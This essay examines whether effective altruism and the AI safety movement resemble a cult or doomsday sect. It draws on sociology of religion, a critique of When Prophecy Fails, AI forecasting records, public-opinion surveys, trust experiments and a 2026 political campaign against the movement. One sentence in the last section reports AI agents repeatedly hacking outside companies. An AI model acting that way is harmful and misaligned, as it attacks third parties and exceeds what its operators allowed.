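Years before most people had heard of AI safety, the scholar of religion Robert Geraci compared popular books on robotics with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008). The ancient writers felt out of place in the world and longed for a new, heavenly one, where they expected people to live in purified bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both complained that human minds learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades, and both predicted that people would soon copy their minds into machines and live for ever as software. In their account, evolution guaranteed this future, a role the ancient writers gave to God.

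Moravec and Kurzweil were optimists, though, while someone who thinks AI will kill everybody expects no new world. In a book excerpt in ThePrint, Geraci calls Hollywood's disaster films "eschatological" rather than apocalyptic, because they show the end of the world without the better one that believers expect to follow. A prediction of extinction alone is eschatological in the same sense. But many people in AI safety expect either extinction or, if researchers can get very powerful AI to do what people want, an end to disease, poverty and perhaps death. They fit Geraci's apocalyptic pattern much better than a policy analyst who worries about AI-designed viruses does.

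In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) accuses the AI industry itself of cult-like belief. Her example is SpaceX, whose pitch to investors relied heavily on the claim that superintelligence is close.

Émile Torres, a former longtermist philosopher, calls EA "a dangerous cult". Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, compares its leaders to televangelists who preach modesty and live in luxury. EA leaders praised Sam Bankman-Fried's humble habits while he flew on private jets and lived in a $35 million penthouse. Effective Ventures, the charity behind several of the movement's main organisations, spent $18.5 million on what Torres calls a castle near Oxford. Torres adds that most members learned of the purchase only from Torres's tweets. The New Atlantis puts the price at £15 million and calculates that this would have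 saved 3,458 people from malaria.

This is decent evidence that some leaders misled the public about Bankman-Fried and misjudged how buying a fifteenth-century manor house would look. It is weaker evidence of a cult, since banks and universities also flatter rich patrons and buy grand buildings. The house also differed from a televangelist's mansion in that Effective Ventures used it for events, not as a home.

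Torres also places EA in a bundle of seven ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism, and has called the bundle a secular religion. According to Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, this treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, although many people fear advanced AI without wanting to upload their minds. Gleiberman's study partly supports Torres, because it found transhumanist hopes among the movement's leaders and most committed members, a group that excludes most people who donate bednets.

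Shyam Sankar, an executive at the data company Palantir, calls EA's "doomsayers" a Leninist vanguard, a small group that claims special insight into the future and the right to make everyone else comply (*The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, 2026). The comparison has some merit, since a few very rich donors pay for much of the work on AI policy, and the resulting laws would bind people who have never heard of effective altruism. Someone who believes that billions of lives are at stake also has a motive to ignore a vote that goes against them.

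Lenin's party had a single political line, enforced it on members and took power by force. AI safety organisations instead brief legislators, as other lobbies do, and the legislators are free to ignore them. Sankar himself describes the movement's donors as "financing a struggle over who controls the future". If the donors are struggling against each other, they don't fit the description of a vanguard well.

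### What scholars mean by a cult

Sociologists of religion use "cult" as a neutral term. Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge distinguish cults from sects by their origins. A sect breaks away from an existing religion, usually to restore what its members consider the true faith, while a cult is a religion that is new to the society around it. By these definitions, early Christianity was a sect in Judaea and a cult in Rome. Stark and Bainbridge also think a religion needs a supernatural element, so effective altruism would be neither a sect nor a cult. The Zizians, who broke with the rationalists and then protested against one of their institutions, behaved more like a sect than the wider movement does.

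The British sociologist Colin Campbell pointed out in 1972 that individual cults tend to collapse quickly while the supply of people interested in them persists. He called this supply the cultic milieu, made up of seekers who read the same magazines, go to the same talks and share a taste for ideas that respectable experts reject. When one group fails, they try another. Brennan thinks rationalists come from this milieu, because they distrust authority and enjoy knowing things other people don't.

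Brennan's claim is about what appeals to recruits. It implies nothing about whether anyone controls them or whether the rejected ideas are false. Worrying about AI was eccentric in 2008, but governments now employ people to work on AI risks.

In everyday speech, a cult is a group that dominates its members. Researchers who want a less loaded term say "high-control group", meaning one that governs much of its members' lives and makes it hard to disagree or leave. The accusation that EA is a dangerous cult depends on this meaning, because holding a new belief or being drawn to odd ones does not by itself put anyone in danger.

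### How members answer the charge

Olvera argues that EA is a set of questions rather than a creed. Its members ask how many people a project would help, whether others are already handling it, whether it would go ahead without their money, and whether the results hold up when tested. The answers have included getting lead out of paint, checking sewage for new diseases and campaigning for more housing. A creed would be unlikely to produce such a mixed list, and people can ask all four questions and still conclude that AI risk isn't worth their money.

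The essayist Venkatesh Rao, who has had friends among the rationalists for nearly twenty years, argues in *EA Safety* (2026) that they are much better at doubting their answers than their method. He says they will readily lower a probability from 80% to 60%, but find it much harder to admit that another culture or someone's practical knowledge might capture something their framework can't represent. A member of one university group recalls hearing someone tell a volunteer that spending time with old people was self-interested rather than altruistic, a remark that makes sense only to a person who has already decided how to measure good.

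Rao is right that questions can presuppose a doctrine. All four of Olvera's questions assume that good deeds can be compared. But economists assume much the same when they compare the benefits of a hospital with those of a road, and few people consider economics departments cults for that reason.

Members also say, correctly, that EA has no single leader. MacAskill and Yudkowsky disagree in public about the chance of extinction, and neither can settle the matter for anyone else. Power is still concentrated, because two institutions move most of the money in effective giving and ordinary members don't elect the people who run them.

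The reply that members openly criticise their own movement has similar limits. They do publish long critiques of it, and in 2022 they ran a contest with prizes for the best ones. But writing one takes more courage for a researcher whose next grant depends on the organisation being criticised than for a programmer with a job elsewhere.

Leaving is also easy for most people, who probably risk little more than some teasing when they stop identifying with the movement. It is much harder for someone whose employer, landlord and friends all belong to it.

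Many members don't expect doom, which critics who see a doomsday cult need to explain. When asked about doom, people in Olvera's AI safety circles tend to talk about power grids, biological weapons or the health of democracy. At least one member has complained that EA isn't enough like a church, and wanted something warm and inclusive, with more friendship and less treatment of people as thinking machines.

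### Lifton's criteria

The best-known checklist for a high-control group comes from the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton. In the 1950s he interviewed forty people in Hong Kong who had been through political "thought reform" in China, and his 1961 book described eight features of the environment that had influenced them. Critics of new religions later adopted the list. The table applies the list to EA and AI safety as a whole, then to Leverage Research as its former members describe it.

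| Lifton's criterion | EA and AI safety as a whole | Leverage Research |
|---|---|---|
| Milieu control: the group controls what members hear and whom they meet | No. Most live and work among outsiders | Mostly. Members lived together and had few outside friends |
| Mystical manipulation: leaders stage events that seem spontaneous or fated | Barely. Some leaders planned when newcomers would hear about AI | Partly. Many believed in occult powers, but nobody seems to have staged this |
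| Demand for purity: members must keep striving for perfection | Partly. The philosophy sets no limit on giving, but a tenth of income satisfies most people | Probably. Colleagues searched each other's minds for faults |
| Confession: members must expose their private thoughts | No. People post their mistakes by choice | Yes. Sessions could last six hours |
| Sacred science: the doctrine claims to be scientific and nobody may question it | Partly. Members dispute conclusions more than methods | Partly. Researchers sought a complete theory of the mind, but changed it when it fell short |
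| Loaded language: jargon takes the place of thought | Partly. "X-risk" is everywhere, but outsiders can look it up | Yes. "Demons" began as a metaphor and became literal |
| Doctrine over person: theory overrules experience | Sometimes, when people neglect themselves for the cause | Yes. Passing irritation could count as proof of not loving a partner |
| Dispensing of existence: only members deserve to live | No. The aim is to save everybody | No sign of it |

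The movement as a whole gets no clear yes, and Leverage gets three. Someone else could reasonably grade several rows differently, because Lifton gave no threshold for any of them. Armies and medical schools would also meet a few of the criteria. The difference between the columns is harder to dispute, and it comes mainly from whether people had a life outside the group.

An average for the whole movement can also hide differences between members. A member who lives in a group house and works for an organisation that shares its beliefs may have a life closer to the right-hand column. Leverage drew its people from rationalist and EA circles, so the movement can score low and still bear some responsibility for the small groups that form at its edges.

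### When Prophecy Fails

People who think of AI safety as a doomsday cult have a ready prediction that its members will believe harder and recruit more if the world doesn't end. The idea comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter.

Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that aliens wrote messages through her hand. The messages said that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue believers the day before. The psychologists and their paid observers joined her group, pretending to believe. According to the book, the saucers didn't come, and Martin then received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had avoided reporters now telephoned them.

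Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done. Someone who has lost a job over the flood can't easily admit that it was never coming. Persuading other people eases the discomfort, because every convert makes the belief seem more reasonable.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, checked the story against Festinger's own papers, some of which a university library had only recently unsealed. The group had been looking for recruits for months before the predicted flood. Charles Laughead, a doctor and Martin's most important follower, sent the prophecy to editors. According to *When Prophecy Fails*, none of them printed it, but Kelly found it in a September 1954 magazine. The researchers' notes also describe Laughead and others trying to get five visiting teenagers to delight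 in being among the 144,000 people whom the aliens would save.

The observers influenced the group they were studying. Members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain why no one had come, and walked out. Laughead followed and, at Riecken's request, gave him a passionate speech about keeping faith. Riecken then went back in and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin cheered up, started writing and produced the message about the light. The central event of the book therefore happened just after Riecken, one of its authors, had intervened. Another observer faked alien messages for a member she disliked.

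Afterwards the group broke up. In 1955 Martin told a flying saucer magazine that she hadn't really expected the aliens to pick her up physically. She went on channelling messages under another name for the rest of her life. Her later followers compiled twenty-four volumes of teachings, none of which contains a defence of the prediction.

Kelly is very convincing about the recruiting and the interference, because the evidence comes from the researchers' own notes. The members' private beliefs are harder to establish. Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife ever recanted, but they stopped writing about the prophecy, and Kelly infers from this that they gave it up. Martin may have played down her belief in 1955 because newspapers had ridiculed her. *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025) quotes a report in The Debrief that accepts the ethical breaches but notes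 that not everyone thinks Kelly overturns the older work. Laboratory research that doesn't depend on Martin's case also supports dissonance theory.

Even before Kelly, there was evidence against the claim that failed prophecies make believers recruit harder. A 1962 study of a Pentecostal group whose predicted apocalypse didn't happen found no surge in recruiting. Studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions hurt recruitment, and a Baha'i group that wrongly predicted disaster lost members and enthusiasm.

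Even so, many scholars of religion have believed that groups usually survive a failed prophecy. Kelly attributes this belief to survivorship bias, since researchers can visit a sect that still exists but may never hear of one that folded. An influential review listed five groups as survivors, but two of them had broken up immediately and a third had lost a large part of its membership.

This mattered to rationalists because Yudkowsky's essay "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs" uses *When Prophecy Fails* as a source. He argued that when a prediction fails, the doubters leave first and the people who remain are more extreme on average. A post on the rationalists' forum, *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, pointed out that his essay now needed to be reexamined, and that Festinger's team had itself made a dramatic prediction that failed. Yudkowsky's argument still holds if only the doubters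 leave, but nearly everybody in Martin's group seems to have left.

### Forecasts that can be scored

These studies suggest that if the AI safety movement predicted extinction on a particular date and the date passed, it would be more likely to shrink than to become more zealous. The comparison is limited because Martin made one central prediction, for a particular day, and everyone could see it fail. People who worry about AI make many forecasts, often with probabilities attached, and most are about events less severe than extinction.

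In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, reviewed 18 months of predictions about AI progress. He found that superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take between six and eighteen months.

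| What people were predicting | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
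| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open maths problem of Millennium Prize standard | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Seems to have happened in September 2026, according to Todd, though formal validation could take years |

Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

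AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the forecasters a much worse record. Of the five predictions it had settled by August 2026, only one came true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the ledger collects the most prominent predictions, and three of the four misses came from the heads of AI companies, whose forecasts Todd also found too early. Five predictions are also too few to say much about anyone's judgement.

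Todd's review is good evidence against the idea that people who expected rapid progress were simply carried away by one another's excitement, since they predicted it better than the professionals did. But the review supports only their forecasts of what AI can do, and none of the forecasts in the table is about extinction. The leaders of AI companies also expected rapid progress, and they are building the systems. If powerful AI is dangerous, the danger is closer than most people expected, but a high score on a maths test doesn't show whether anyone can control the system that earned it.

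Forecasts of extinction are also very hard to score, because nobody would be left to score them if extinction happened, and survival does little to distinguish even forecasters who disagree greatly. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10%, another puts it at 50%, and an onlooker trusts them equally. If humanity survives the decade, the first forecaster will have given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 50%, so the onlooker's confidence in the first should rise from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%.

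The movement could therefore be wrong for a long time without ever having a night like Martin's, when a prediction clearly failed. The best its forecasters can do is say in advance what they expect to see along the way if the danger is real, and admit it when they don't see it. Todd set a fair example when he called his estimate for the maths problem, a 7% chance by the end of 2027, "woefully off". But he had underestimated AI, which is easier for someone who warns about it to admit than having overestimated it.

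### Why a likeness to religion doesn't refute a claim about risk

Geraci argues in *Engineering Prophecies* that the parallels with religion "call into question the likelihood of transcendent machines and immortal robot bodies". Part of the argument is that people have been predicting the end or the transformation of the world for more than two thousand years and it hasn't happened, so anyone who hears a new prediction should start out sceptical.

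The failure of past doomsday prophecies is a sensible starting point for judging warnings about AI, but it matters less once there is other evidence. Earlier prophets relied on visions and scripture, so their failures are little evidence against AI researchers if those researchers rely on experiments. If the researchers rely on something closer to visions, that is a better objection than their resemblance to prophets. The track record is also lopsided, because nobody would survive to record a correct forecast of human extinction.

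Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a claim merely because of where it came from or why people like it. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for the earth, a doomsday sect would be delighted, and some people would believe the astronomers mainly because the news gave their lives a purpose. Neither reaction would change the asteroid's orbit. The same principle applies to critics of the movement. Sankar's employer sells AI software to governments, so he has a reason to prefer lighter rules, but his comparison with Lenin should be judged by what the movement does.

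Research on the religious features of AI safety can explain why the idea of extinction attracts and absorbs some people, and why they sometimes talk as if they had been chosen, but it can't show how likely extinction is.

### When agreement is weak evidence

However, most people can't check the technical arguments about AI themselves. They have to rely on others, so it matters a great deal how those others came to agree.

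Suppose ten people answer a yes-or-no question about AI, each has a 60% chance of being right, and all ten say yes. If they worked it out separately, each answer multiplies the odds in favour of yes by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, so ten answers raise even odds to about 58 to 1, a probability of 98%. If nine of them copied the first, the ten answers provide no more evidence than one, and the probability is 60%.

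Real groups fall somewhere in between. The forum user leaned towards longtermism in 2020 because all the smart effective altruists did. If many of them had also relied on each other's opinions, their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. Agreement is also weaker evidence when people learned the argument from the same few writers, or when a doubter risks losing friends or a job. It is weaker still when the doubters have already left, because the people who remain are the ones who were persuaded.

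Social pressure seems to change what effective altruists say in public more than what they privately think, so their agreement on an anonymous survey is better evidence than their agreement in conversation at a conference.

Observers can also easily misjudge the direction of a bias. One reader of forecasts about human-level AI used to think that forecasters gave dates that were too early because they hoped to live to see it, but later decided that they were biased toward dates that were too late. Anyone who explains a forecast by the forecaster's motives should check whether they could have explained the opposite forecast just as easily.

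Discounting a group's testimony takes the listener back towards their original view. Somebody who concludes that 600 AI safety researchers are mostly repeating one another has less reason to believe that AI is dangerous, but no new reason to think it is safe. For that they would need evidence from the AI systems themselves, or the opinion of competent people with no stake in the answer. Such people are hard to find, since many of those who understand the systems best own shares in the companies that build them.

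## Surveys and experiments on public trust in the movements

People who can't check the arguments about AI have to decide how far to trust those who make them. Most Americans had never heard of effective altruism by 2025, so researchers have described the movement to participants and asked what they think of it, or asked them to judge an imaginary person who tries to do the most good. All of this work was done before September 2026, when the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name.

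### How many people have heard of effective altruism

Rethink Priorities, which runs the EA Survey, also runs Pulse, a series of large surveys of the American public. It questioned about 5,600 adults for the second wave, between February and April 2025, and weighted the answers to match the adult population by age, sex, income, race, education, region and party.

Researchers estimate that 12% of adults would pick "effective altruism" from a list of terms as something they had heard of, but that 8% would pick "globally neutral advocacy", a term the researchers invented. *How many people have heard of effective altruism?*, which describes an earlier survey, suggests that few people who wrongly say they have heard of a term are lying. When a phrase sounds familiar and they aren't sure, they say yes to avoid looking ignorant.

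The researchers therefore asked everyone who picked "effective altruism" whether they had at least a basic understanding of it, and asked those who said yes to explain it in their own words. An answer passed the strict test if it clearly mentioned a core idea, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or a career, or referred to somebody associated with the movement. A vaguer but broadly correct answer passed a looser test. Definitions copied from the internet didn't count. Between 1% and 2% of adults passed the looser test, and fewer than 1% passed the strict one. Some people who knew the term may not have bothered to explain it, but the true figure is probably much closer to 2% than to 12%.

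The table shows what people claimed to have heard of before any checks.

| Term, organisation or person | Share of US adults who said they had heard of it, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Doctors Without Borders | 63% |
| OpenAI | 62% |
| Gates Foundation | 59% |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | 20% |
| FTX | 16% |
| "Effective altruism" | 12% |
| "Globally neutral advocacy" (invented) | 8% |
| GiveWell | 6% |
| "Longtermism" | 5% |
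| Open Philanthropy | 4% |
| William MacAskill | 1% to 2%, about the same as an invented name |

Few Americans knew of effective altruism before or after the collapse of FTX. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* reports that in October 2023 about 16% of adults claimed to know the term, 3% seemed to know it after some checks, and about 1% passed a stricter test. These results were roughly in line with a poll from May 2022, six months before the collapse. They support Reardon's argument that effective altruists greatly overestimated how much the public blamed them, since most people couldn't have connected the fraud with a movement they had never heard of.

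The few people who know about EA differ from the general public. In the 2025 survey, men were two to three times as likely as women to pass the tests of awareness. Awareness was highest between the ages of 25 and 45, and it rose with income and education. Among people who had been to university, those from a selected group of elite institutions were more likely to know about EA. People with these backgrounds are more likely than most to become officials, journalists or large donors, so their opinion of the movement may matter out of proportion to their numbers.

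### What people think of it

Of the people who passed one of the tests, 65% to 70% had a positive view of EA and 20% to 28% a negative one. These percentages come from very few people, since 1% of 5,600 is 56, so a figure of 65% could easily be 12 points too high or too low. According to *Pulse 2024*, 51% of those who passed the strict test in the 2024 wave were positive and 38% were negative. Rethink Priorities found no reliable difference between the two waves, despite the large apparent improvement in a year.

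People who had heard of FTX rated EA lower than people who hadn't. The averages were 4.4 and 5.6 among those who passed the strict test, and 4.5 and 5.5 among those who passed the looser one. Gaps this large would rarely arise by chance. The obvious explanation is that the scandal put people off, though people who follow financial news might have rated EA lower anyway. Mentioning the scandal was also enough to pass the strict test, so some people in this comparison may know EA only through its connection to the fraud.

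Near the end of the survey, people who had not heard of EA read a short description of it, and 57% reacted positively, 36% were neutral and 7% reacted negatively. The friendly description began with evidence and reasoning, gave the example of comparing charities by how much they achieve per dollar, and mentioned artificial intelligence only at the end. It resembles what Gleiberman calls the movement's public version. Respondents might have reacted differently to a description that began with human extinction or the welfare of shrimp.

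Among Democrats, 67% liked the description and 4% disliked it, compared with 50% and 10% of Republicans. Reactions had become slightly less positive since 2024, most of all among Republicans, older people and people with less education. So Republicans had already become slightly less favorable to the movement more than a year before the administration turned against it. Women and Black and Hispanic respondents liked the idea more than average but were less likely than average to have heard of it.

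### Which names and descriptions people like

Effective altruists have long argued about whether to present their work as effective altruism, as longtermism or simply as preventing particular disasters. Rethink Priorities tested some of these options in three pilot studies. Open Philanthropy's *Rethink Priorities effective altruism brand strategy research* lists a grant of $88,240 for experiments of this kind. The researchers' funder therefore had a stake in the results, but they reflected poorly on one of the movement's preferred terms.

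In the first study, about 1,400 American adults read descriptions of eight causes and rated how much they would like a movement that promoted giving resources to each. For each cause, the researchers randomly showed people either a mild description or a more controversial one. The mild description for AI was "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation", and the controversial one mentioned threats that could lead to human extinction.

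The controversial descriptions generally did worse, but the gap varied widely between causes. People quite liked reducing the suffering of animals in factory farms, but were much less keen on ending factory farming and campaigning against the consumption of animal products. For pandemics, the wording made no apparent difference, even though the controversial version warned of the destruction of humanity. The researchers suggest that such a warning may no longer sound alarmist after Covid. Protecting digital minds was less popular than the other causes however it was described, though many people rated it neutrally.

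The second study separated the movement's terms from the ideas behind them. The researchers randomly divided about 2,100 American adults into three groups. One group (690 people) rated terms such as "effective altruism" and "existential risk reduction" without an explanation, another (696) rated descriptions without the terms, and the last (710) saw both. People rated most terms lower than their descriptions, mainly because more of them stayed neutral about a phrase they didn't understand. They rated "effective giving" about as highly without an explanation, presumably because its meaning is mostly clear. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" was also fairly popular without an explanation.

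"Longtermism" did badly in all three groups. When the researchers asked people to choose their most and least preferred items, more people chose it as their least preferred than any other item, and fewer chose it as their most preferred.

In the third study, about 1,200 British adults rated terms, shown with descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 7. AI safety (6.00), global catastrophic risk reduction (5.95) and pandemic preparedness were rated highest. Effective altruism, effective giving (5.65) and action on climate change were rated slightly lower, and longtermism much lower (4.75). The researchers estimate that around 70% of people would choose effective giving over longtermism if they had to pick one. Respondents were also most interested in learning more about global catastrophic risk reduction and AI safety, and least interested in longtermism.

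Users of Manifold, a site where people bet on predictions, got four of six questions about the studies wrong. They wrongly expected effective altruism to rank above global catastrophic risk reduction, and effective giving to rank above AI safety.

A score of 4.75 is still above the midpoint of the scale, so the British respondents were lukewarm about longtermism rather than hostile to it. The comparison was also a little unfair, because it set a moral theory against a practical project, which is easier to like. The researchers described longtermism as a view about moral priorities hundreds or thousands of years ahead, and catastrophic risk reduction as work against pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. Each person also rated several items together, which invites comparison, and someone who heard only about longtermism might rate it higher. Rethink Priorities warns against relying too heavily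 on pilots that tested a single description of each idea.

Later experiments tested phrases that the Centre for Effective Altruism was considering for its website. *Framing EA* (Moss, 2025) reports that slogans about doing "the most good" won more support than slogans about "doing good better", the title of MacAskill's 2015 book. A second experiment gave the same result. So people don't seem to mind a movement that wants to do the most good, but they are warier of individuals who act on that goal.

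### How people judge someone who maximises good

In 2016 the psychologists Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett published a series of experiments on how people judge strangers by their answers to moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a man in front of it. Pushing him is the utilitarian, or consequentialist, choice, which judges an act only by its outcome, while refusing is the deontological choice, which treats some acts as wrong even when they would save lives. Participants tended to trust people who refused to push the man more than people who would push him.

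Several other experiments found the same, according to Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023). But in one scenario from the original experiments, a wounded soldier begged his comrades to kill him before the enemy could capture and torture him, and participants trusted people who would do it more than people who would leave him behind.

Distrust of utilitarians makes some sense. In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) point out that a strict consequentialist should steal your laptop if selling it would pay for saving children's lives. Ellison's testimony about Bankman-Fried suggests that this worry has some basis in practice.

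Effective altruists stand out for their belief in impartiality, the idea that a stranger's welfare counts as much as a relative's. Most don't recommend theft or killing one person to save others. Everett and colleagues tested how people judge impartiality in four studies with 2,086 participants in total. Some of the studies also included dilemmas about harming one person to save others.

The first study analysed answers from 192 Americans. Some read about Susan, a grandmother who wins $2,000 and can either pay to repair her grandson's car or buy mosquito nets through the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that GiveWell recommends. Others read about Janet, an engineer who can spend a weekend cheering up her lonely mother or rebuilding the homes of flooded families. In some versions the woman helped strangers and said this would bring more happiness to more people, while in others she helped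 her family and cited her duties.

The table gives the average ratings out of 7. The effect size is the gap between the averages, measured in standard deviations, and researchers usually consider 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

| How participants rated her | Helped her family | Helped strangers | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 5.91 | 5.93 | 0.02 |
| Trustworthy | 6.02 | 5.60 | 0.37 |
| Loyal | 6.55 | 4.64 | 1.61 |
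| Warm | 6.27 | 5.28 | 0.81 |
| Competent | 6.05 | 5.77 | 0.25 |
| Good as a friend | 6.10 | 5.05 | 0.87 |
| Good as a spouse | 6.09 | 4.90 | 0.97 |
| Good as a boss | 5.33 | 5.33 | 0.00 |
| Good as a political leader | 4.53 | 5.13 | 0.42 |
| Driven by strategic, reasoned motives | 3.18 | 4.81 | 0.91 |
| Driven by altruistic, empathic motives | 5.53 | 5.49 | 0.03 |

Participants thought that a woman who helped strangers was just as moral and altruistic as one who helped her family. They doubted her loyalty and would rather not have her as a friend or wife, but they thought she would make a better president. They trusted her only modestly less, and her rating of 5.60 was still high. Across all four studies, people preferred the partial person for close relationships but not for political leadership. They objected much more strongly to someone who was willing to harm one person for the sake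 of many, and they did so for every kind of role.

### Trust in people who agree

Bostyn and colleagues suspected that the distrust of utilitarians was partly due to the dilemmas researchers had used. They registered their plan with a journal before collecting data, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards. Participants imagined a military hospital where gas is leaking into a room of patients. A doctor can vent it into another room, where it will harm a single soldier instead.

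Each participant learned how eight supposed partners had answered versions of this dilemma, then decided how many of ten credits to give each one. The researchers tripled whatever a participant gave, and the partner could return some of it or keep it all, so participants had a reason to give more to partners they trusted.

Most participants placed more trust in partners who agreed with them. Those who would sacrifice the soldier rated a like-minded partner about 1.2 points higher on a five-point trust scale, and gave them 2.7 more credits, than a partner who disagreed. For those who wouldn't sacrifice him, the differences were about 0.8 points and 1.5 credits. Because most participants chose the utilitarian answer, utilitarian partners were trusted more overall.

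The researchers excluded 470 of their 1,400 participants, mostly for failing a question that may have been confusing, but the main results were the same with everyone included. A bigger limitation is that the main study used only one basic story, although their pilot study found the same pattern for pushing a man in front of a trolley, a choice most people reject. They also report that the pattern appears in the 2018 studies by Everett's team that used such dilemmas.

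If agreement explains most of the distrust, people may distrust Susan because most of them would have fixed the car. In her dilemma, 81% of participants thought the money should go to the grandson. Everett and colleagues adjusted their results for how wrong participants thought it was to help the strangers, but that adjustment can't rule out that people who would have bought the nets trusted her more while the majority trusted her less. If so, effective altruists would be trusted most by other effective altruists, which could help explain why some members prefer to live and work together.

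People may also be wrong about whom to trust. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* describes a game in which participants judged deontologists to be more trustworthy than consequentialists, but the deontologists were no more trustworthy when members of both groups could return money entrusted to them.

### Reasoning, coldness or neglect

People might distrust an effective altruist for calculating, for seeming cold or for neglecting people close by. Susan's story doesn't distinguish between these reasons, because she both gave her money to strangers and explained her choice in terms of total happiness.

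Montealegre and colleagues compared people who deliberate about their donations with people who donate out of empathy, and found that participants considered the deliberators less moral and less desirable as social partners. A possible explanation is that people read empathy as a sign of character. Someone who is moved by a stranger's suffering will probably care about a friend's troubles too, while someone who calculates before donating might also calculate before helping a friend.

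According to that explanation, people dislike the reasoning because it makes the reasoner seem cold. *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment* found a similar split in dilemmas about sacrifice, where participants associated deontological answers with warmth and utilitarian ones with competence. A reputation for competence without warmth is useful to a charity evaluator but can be a drawback in social settings.

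In *Biased benevolence*, Law, Campbell and Gaesser (2021) ran four studies on how people judge helpers who neglect those close to them. In the scenarios, a helper could do more good by giving a socially distant person resources that would otherwise have gone to someone closer. Participants considered doing so less morally acceptable. They also expected the helper to have worse relationships, which made them less willing to cooperate with the helper.

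This evidence suggests that neglecting people close by damages trust the most. Susan's largest losses were in loyalty and suitability as a spouse, which are mainly about how somebody treats their own people. Montealegre's result suggests that people also judge someone less favorably for deliberating, though nobody has compared the two effects directly. An experiment could do so by describing a donor who gives to strangers either out of feeling or after a calculation, and either from spare money or at a grandson's expense. If neglect matters most, people should trust a donor who calculates and gives spare money more than one who gives out of feeling at the grandson's expense.

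There is also some evidence on whether impartial people neglect those close to them. *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality* studied people who had donated a kidney to a stranger, together with the person closest to each donor. Those closest to the donors did not report worse relationships. Kidney donors are not a sample of effective altruists, and people who felt neglected may have been less willing to take part. Still, the result does not support the fear that generosity towards strangers harms close relationships.

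Most effective altruists also never face Susan's choice in public. When a programmer gives away a tenth of a salary, nobody can identify a relative who would otherwise have received the money. A critic who wants listeners to feel that someone has gone without has to name that person.

### The campaign of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development, after AI agents repeatedly hacked outside companies. The Trump administration wanted faster development and saw the warnings as a threat to America's lead over China. Trump called fears of AI a hoax, and the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, traced the push for AI safety to a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty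 dystopian". David Sacks, a Trump adviser, accused groups linked to EA of belonging to a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

*Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy, which officials kept up for weeks. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric", according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026).

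A more detailed memo circulated in the White House later that month. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, report that a political adviser to Trump wrote it from outside the White House. The memo accuses EA of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". It names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. It also mentions abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without directly tying any of these to Dario Amodei.

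Every comparison in that quotation accuses effective altruists of neglecting somebody close for the sake of somebody distant. The experiments suggest that this attack is effective, because it brings to mind neglected relatives, whom people don't usually think of when they hear about a donation. It is also misleading about where the money goes, since by Moore's estimate global health gets about five times as much as animals do. The charge of preferring foreigners to citizens is closer to the truth, since effective altruists deliberately send bednets to poor countries, where a dollar can do more good.

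The framing studies may also explain why the attacks target "effective altruism" rather than "AI safety". If Americans resemble the British respondents, "AI safety" is popular and few people would object to it. "Effective altruism" was slightly less popular even with a friendly description, and most Americans had no opinion of it that an attacker would need to change. Forlini reports a similar interpretation, that the campaign is meant to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. The attacks also treat bednet donors, AI researchers and protesters as one group. Simpson and colleagues thought such confusion could deprive moderates of the benefit of a radical flank.

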